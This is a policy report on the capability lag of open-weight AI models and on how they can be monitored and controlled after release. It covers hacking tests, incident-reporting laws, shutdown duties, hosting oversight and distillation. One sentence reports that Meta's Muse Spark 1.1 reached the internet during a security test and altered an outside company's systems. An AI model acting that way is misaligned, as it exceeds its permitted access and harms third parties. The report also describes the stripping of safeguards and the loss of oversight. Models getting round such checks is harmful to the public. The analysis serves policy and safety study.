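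The "not clearly better" rule is generous. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When they required its main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose by two months, to six. The 5% rule also favours models with few test results, because an uncertain score is more likely to come out ahead by chance. The difference matters to a developer that needs to discover a harm before open-weight models catch up.

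The lag can also be measured only for scores that open-weight models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could calculate the lag at that score until an open-weight model reached it.

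Epoch AI also measures the gap in points, which averaged 8 in early 2026. That is about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. By this measure, open-weight models look further behind than the average lag of four months suggests.

### Why estimates differ

Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026. In November its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The July and November scores are not comparable because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. Raschka instead uses another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368.

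Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that using one fixed set of tests for all past models is a mistake, because every benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Tests hard enough for 2026 models give 2023 models scores so low that their ranking is unreliable, as yaroslavvb acknowledges.

The measured lag can more than double depending on which open-weight model is chosen. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights were released, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026, about three months behind the best Chinese one. A government worried about what anyone can download should measure from the best open-weight model of any country, but a company that may use only American models faces the longer lag.

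Developers can also train a model to score highly on well-known tests. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse, relative to closed ones, on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. It thinks developers of open-weight models may train more for the public tests. If so, lags based on public scores are too short. The lag also depends on a test's subject. On questions about photographs of furniture assembly, which require visual and spatial reasoning, open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

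Tom's Hardware forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and stronger defences against distillation. Raschka's December figures do not show such a lag, but restrictions introduced in the autumn would mainly affect models still in training.

### Lags in hacking ability

General scores are a poor guide to specific dangers, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and also had them attack simulated company networks. Completing the attack on one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

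| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

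AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The last row suggests a lag at or above the top of the newer range, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. It warns that the results do not measure abilities other than hacking.

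Two other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models on a hacking index from Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete, puts the lag at about 5.7 months.

An open-weight model that trails closed ones by half a year can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

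### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. According to Taboga, it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka puts its lag at 95 days when the weights came out, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. K3 could rank third while being three months behind because few companies had released a better model in that time.

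Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness.

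In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker who can make many attempts would care more about that one success than about the average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

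### The hardware needed for a private copy

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The published files are already compact, at about 4.5 bits per weight. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory attached to its processors. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of such memory, so K3 would need at least 12 H200s. At the early 2025 price of $32,000 each, the chips would cost $384,000, not including the servers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which leaves room to serve many people at once, since each conversation needs its own memory.

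For the same $384,000, a customer could buy 25.6 billion tokens of K3's output at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Buying the chips therefore makes sense mainly for very heavy users and people who will pay a lot for privacy. Others can rent hardware or use a host, though hosts also have limited capacity. Taboga notes that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it could not meet demand.

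K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Moonshot could use that agreement to ask for monitoring. Organisations that use K3 only internally do not need the agreement.

Hardware requirements delay private use more than they prevent it, because smaller models improve too. Developers distil large models into small ones and train small models on more data. According to Epoch AI, training data per active weight in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models of any kind within a year. Zhang cites that study as evidence that open-weight models in general lag by six months to a year, but the study is about models that fit on home computers.

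Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash fits the pattern. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, one-eightieth as many as K3. It scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, at least ten months earlier. At four bits each, those weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. If the pattern holds, a model running on a home computer could match K3's general scores by about spring 2027. A small model may still know fewer obscure facts than a large one with the same score, and some dangerous projects depend on such facts.

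### Biology

Open-weight models may be closer to closed ones in biology than their general scores suggest. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

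OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. But on Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025, so it was at least six months behind. The biology result comes from a single test, and the scores may be close only because the test was poor at separating the models.

Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones. According to AISI, the best models now outperform people with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and working out why experiments fail. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Only a separate test could show whether it also matches Opus 4.6 in biology.

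### Closed models that few people can use fully

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use, but developers may reach the same scores earlier with private models. Developers also limit some finished models to selected users. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, which Epoch AI estimates was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen, and says its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match them.

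UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before comparing them with K3, but the public versions keep those safeguards on and may refuse tasks they are able to do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone without special permission may therefore get more help with hacking from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. For that person, the practical lag could be zero, even though K3 is far behind in the tests.

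In November 2026 the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The eight-point difference cannot be converted into a lag in months without knowing how hard the remaining tasks are. An attack cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol. The head of Vals thinks restrictions on access to closed models may work less well than their developers expected.

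## Rules and substitutes for monitoring open-weight models after release

Open-weight models can catch up with closed ones within months, so laws written for the most capable models soon apply to open-weight models whose developers have no logs of how people use them. The European Union, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents. A developer without logs can still comply, mainly because it has to report only incidents it learns about.

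### Legal duties once the weights are public

The EU AI Act spares developers some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, if they publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations poses such risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce the risks and protect them against theft. They must also track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Tse and colleagues note that these duties apply to openly licensed models too.

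Tracking is the hard part for a developer whose model runs on other people's machines. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, suggests several ways to monitor a model after release. Analysing usage logs requires a hosted service, but without one a developer can still collect feedback, pay people who find faults, and watch software repositories and public forums. For serious incidents, the code also suggests checking police reports, the press and research papers. Developers have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. That period starts when they learn that their model played a part, so it never starts if they don't learn of the harm.

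The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could close its service and delete its files, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

Tse and colleagues explain that people who alter a model become its legal provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The journalist who removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes used far less than that, so most people who strip safeguards would probably take on no duties under this test.

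The code's security commitment also does not apply to a closed model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since thieves gain little from weights weaker than those available for free. As more capable open-weight models are released, the exemption covers more of other developers' closed models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report. These deadlines all depend on the developer knowing about an incident. One of California's categories,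 unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, barely fits open-weight models, because everyone has access to weights that a developer has published.

California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a security company that found an altered model on a criminal's server could tell the state even if the developer knew nothing about it. Without such reports, a simple count of incidents could make closed models look more dangerous than open-weight ones, because developers with good logs will find more incidents and have to report them.

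Congress may add a federal reporting duty. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants reporting to be mandatory and the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. An order to halt deployment could stop a developer's service and any host within the government's jurisdiction, but the authorities could not enforce it on a private machine they did not know about.

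### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier tried to make developers keep the ability to withdraw their models. Under SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, a developer could not have started training a covered model until it was able to carry out a full shutdown. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

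Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any derivative models, but only where the developer controlled them. A company could therefore have published its weights without breaking the shutdown rule. It would still have had to take reasonable care that its model and derivatives of it did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill thus relied on precautions before release to deal with copies that the developer could not switch off.

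The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, including cloud companies, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used to train or run models. Operators could then have stopped some copies that the developer could not, but only those running on rented hardware for customers who had bought that much capacity. Someone renting a few chips to run a finished model would have fallen far below the threshold.

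Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown duty.

### Who could monitor instead

Other companies and public bodies could take over some of the monitoring that the developer loses. Tse and colleagues see the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that run them as the main places where identity checks and usage monitoring can still happen.

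| Party | Hosting arrangements it reaches | What it sees | What it can stop | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing platform | Open-weight models on other hosts and on users' own machines, at the moment of download | Accounts or internet addresses, and the files they take | Further downloads from its own site | Low, unless downloaders must prove who they are |
| Independent host | Open-weight models on another host | Prompts, replies and payment details | Use of the model on its own service | High, because it can read what people write |
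| Cloud company renting out hardware | Some models on other hosts, and private copies on rented machines | The customer, the hardware and the hours of use | The rental | Moderate, but high if it inspects the machine's memory or traffic |
| Body collecting incident reports | All four arrangements, where somebody recognises and reports harm | Descriptions of what went wrong | Nothing directly | Mostly borne by victims and people accused of misuse |

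A platform such as Hugging Face can remove dangerous models, and searching it for altered ones doesn't require access to anyone's prompts. But Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. Identity checks would deter some casual users and give the police a list of downloaders, but that list would also show which models researchers, journalists and companies had downloaded. The checks can also fail if one person with access shares the model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

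In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks that governments could still enforce a ban on models that fail safety tests. He argues that people have to get the weights from a platform or run them on someone's servers, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares such a ban to gun control, which he says works even though some criminals remain armed. He also quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only those who obey the law.

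The case reports partly support each of them. Ordinary users tend to take whatever is easy to find, so removing a model from the large platforms should reduce casual misuse. But LLaMA was still being downloaded from Hugging Face three years after Meta asked platforms to remove it. Guns are also a poor comparison, because a smuggled model file, unlike a gun, can be copied for everyone. MacCarthy's other comparison, with laws against child abuse images, fits better. Those laws have not eliminated the images, but they let the police act against anyone caught with them. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot reach foreign servers, which is why he wants an agreement with China.

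Independent hosts are the closest substitute for the developer, because they can hold all three powers over their own service. The developer could help by telling them which kinds of request its model handles dangerously. A host that keeps logs may lose customers to one that promises not to, though a law could require every host to keep them. But many customers choose open-weight models to keep their data to themselves, and strict logging rules could lead hospitals and law firms, as well as criminals, to run the models on private machines. Automated screening that keeps only suspicious exchanges would intrude less on privacy, but it would miss some patterns that are visible only across many requests.

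Cloud companies that only rent out hardware see much less. They know who is paying and for how many chips. If a customer rents enough chips for a model as large as Kimi K3, the company can narrow down what the customer might be running, but it can't do this for a small altered model that fits on a single ordinary graphics card. A cloud company could learn more by inspecting its customers' machines, but that would mean reading data that customers trusted it not to read.

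Governments have begun to use cloud companies to control training. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule applies according to who the customer is and how much computing it buys, so data centres do not need to read prompts, but a small group using a finished model is not affected.

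Of the bodies in the table, only those that collect incident reports could learn about a privately run copy, and only after the harm. An investigator would still have to establish which model the attacker used. Tse and colleagues suggest also using indirect signals, such as misuse of hosted closed models, as a guide to what people are probably doing with downloaded ones. If a new type of fraud appears in Anthropic's logs, a bank could look for that fraud whatever its source. This method is least reliable for people who run models privately to do things that hosts refuse, because those activities may never appear in a host's logs. Tse and colleagues also note that it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

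### Gathering evidence before the weights go out

A developer can do some of its monitoring before it publishes a model's weights and loses the ability to monitor. In a staged release, it first offers the model to selected testers or through its own service, and publishes the weights later, if at all. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as their main example, but Z.AI helped write their framework, so it is citing its own practice.

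During the hosted stage, the developer has logs of what people try to do with the model and can patch the faults it finds. It might find, for example, that customers are using the model to write convincing scam messages in a language its testers never tried. But this evidence comes from people who know they may be watched, using a model with its filters on. Anyone planning to strip the safeguards has good reason to wait until the weights are released. The hosted stage also has to last long enough for slow-developing harms to appear, and a competitor may publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

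Logs collected while a model is hosted cannot replace tests of deliberately altered versions of it. In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues treat such tests as necessary and say auditors need full access to the weights to run them. The developer should repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

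| Zone | Condition | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and platforms take further precautions | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer a hosted service while evaluating whether to publish |
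| Red | The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons or hacking | Suspend or postpone the release |

The green zone's condition is the hardest to meet, because the model has to be acceptable after someone has removed its refusals. Closed models do not face that requirement, so the framework treats open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider community of platforms, hosts and defenders can respond.

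Developers place their own models in these zones by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. The framework recommends an overall judgement and gives no formula for combining the four, so two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Society's ability to cope also varies by country, so a release may be acceptable where cyber defences are strong and unacceptable where they are weak, but published weights reach both places at once. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by the weakest country, but the framework does not set that standard.

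The framework is also voluntary. It leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. Its most practical contribution may be the yellow zone, which gives a developer options between keeping a model private for ever and publishing it irreversibly. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has separately called on model providers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, state prohibited uses and tell users about their responsibilities.

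### The dispute of July 2026

American companies argued publicly over these questions after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models. Reports suggested that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) on 24 July. The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition, and let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they thought the right response was to give defenders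 comparable models and let many people look for faults. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to address unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Most of them had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, whereas a few large AI companies can bargain over prices or design their own chips. Microsoft rents out computers that customers use to run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2. Amazon, which also has a large cloud business, is listed among the later signatories on Microsoft's page for the letter.

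The closed developers split over the letter. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position that set them against researchers and start-ups. By the following weekend, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. A week after the first report, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only leading laboratory that had declined to sign.

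Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but do little about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning either. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, whether or not their weights were public.

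Amodei supported three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. He thought China might agree because it also has reason to fear biological attacks.

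These proposals suit Anthropic commercially, because it sells access to closed models and controls on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accused the company of lobbying to hamstring Chinese rivals. Axios explains the wider charge of regulatory capture, which is that safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Amodei's proposal to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, partly addresses this charge. But a small company with a highly capable open-weight model would not qualify for the exemption and would have to pay for the tests.

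Both sides opposed a general ban and wanted narrow measures against unlawful distillation. They disagreed about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, and about who has to produce the evidence.

The signatories' best reply to Amodei is that closed models fail too, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a defender may need a model that no host can refuse to run. Hugging Face's security team had needed such a model earlier in July. MacCarthy adds that some of the summer's most disturbing incidents involved closed models. For instance, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems.

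Amodei's best reply is that biology may not work like software security. A company can fix a known software flaw in days. But a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years to develop and distribute. He therefore wanted tests, before anyone publishes a model's weights, to determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit.

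Amodei has the stronger case on evidence. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but open release makes evidence of harm scarce, and a government that waited for proof could no longer withdraw the model. This supports testing before release, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a test result must be to justify keeping the weights private. Amodei also doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails.

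MacCarthy would ban such models, open or closed, and make American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. By his account in August, the Trump administration's new voluntary review of advanced models apparently excluded open-weight ones, partly because of the campaign led by Nvidia. He finds it absurd that Meta could avoid the review for Muse Spark 1.2 just by publishing its weights, when Muse Spark 1.1 had already caused an incident. He is right that publishing a model's weights is no reason to test it less. He is less persuasive when he dismisses the objection that users can strip the tested safeguards. He points out that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, but a closed model's host can notice and cut them off. A better answer would be to test the model with its safeguards removed.

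### American measures against unauthorised distillation

The US government had started to act on distillation before the dispute over Kimi K3. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released memorandum NSTM-4, in which it accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the administration to sharing information about these campaigns with American AI companies, developing defences with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. It imposed no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

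The House was considering a bill on the same subject. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. It would protect only closed American models. Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the foreign companies that had extracted abilities from these models and the networks that had supplied fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers, report to Congress, and update its findings every year for three years. AI companies could also share information with the government in confidence.

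The government would then decide whether to put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. The president could also block their property in the United States, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the president bargaining power, because a company that stops distilling can hope to escape punishment. It also argues that the reports to Congress would be useful because they could show how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation.

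The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, agrees that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop large state-backed campaigns, but it wants Congress to narrow the bill to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A separate bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for detecting them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

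Companies also hesitate to warn one another about suspicious accounts because they fear breaking competition law. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they said competition law should not block legitimate information sharing. This guidance could also help independent hosts of open-weight models recognise a user who spreads harmful requests across several hosts.

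In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions over distillation, but the sanctions that followed in the autumn were over a different issue. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department penalised five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. A week later, China's commerce ministry proposed rules that would let it bar foreign companies from trade and investment if they infringed Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

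The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, with no further formal step known by December. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain after the Democrats won both chambers in November. If Congress does not pass H.R. 8283 before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

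The AI companies' own defences may have had more effect so far. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November, cites an unnamed source who said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is right, Z.AI depended to some extent on American models. The source did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused, and neither Z.AI nor Moonshot responded to Reuters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation mainly affect updates to existing models, while limits on computing power will matter more for the next generation.

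None of these measures would let an American developer read, patch or withdraw a student model that already exists, and some could reduce the monitoring that remains. If sanctions made American hosts drop Chinese open-weight models, customers who already had the weights could run them on their own machines, where no host would keep logs. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would affect hosting and licensing, and would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on these models. A seven-month investigation by two House committees, described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, found such models widespread in the American economy and their use hard to track. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and the company behind the programming tool Cursor had built its main model on one of Moonshot's.
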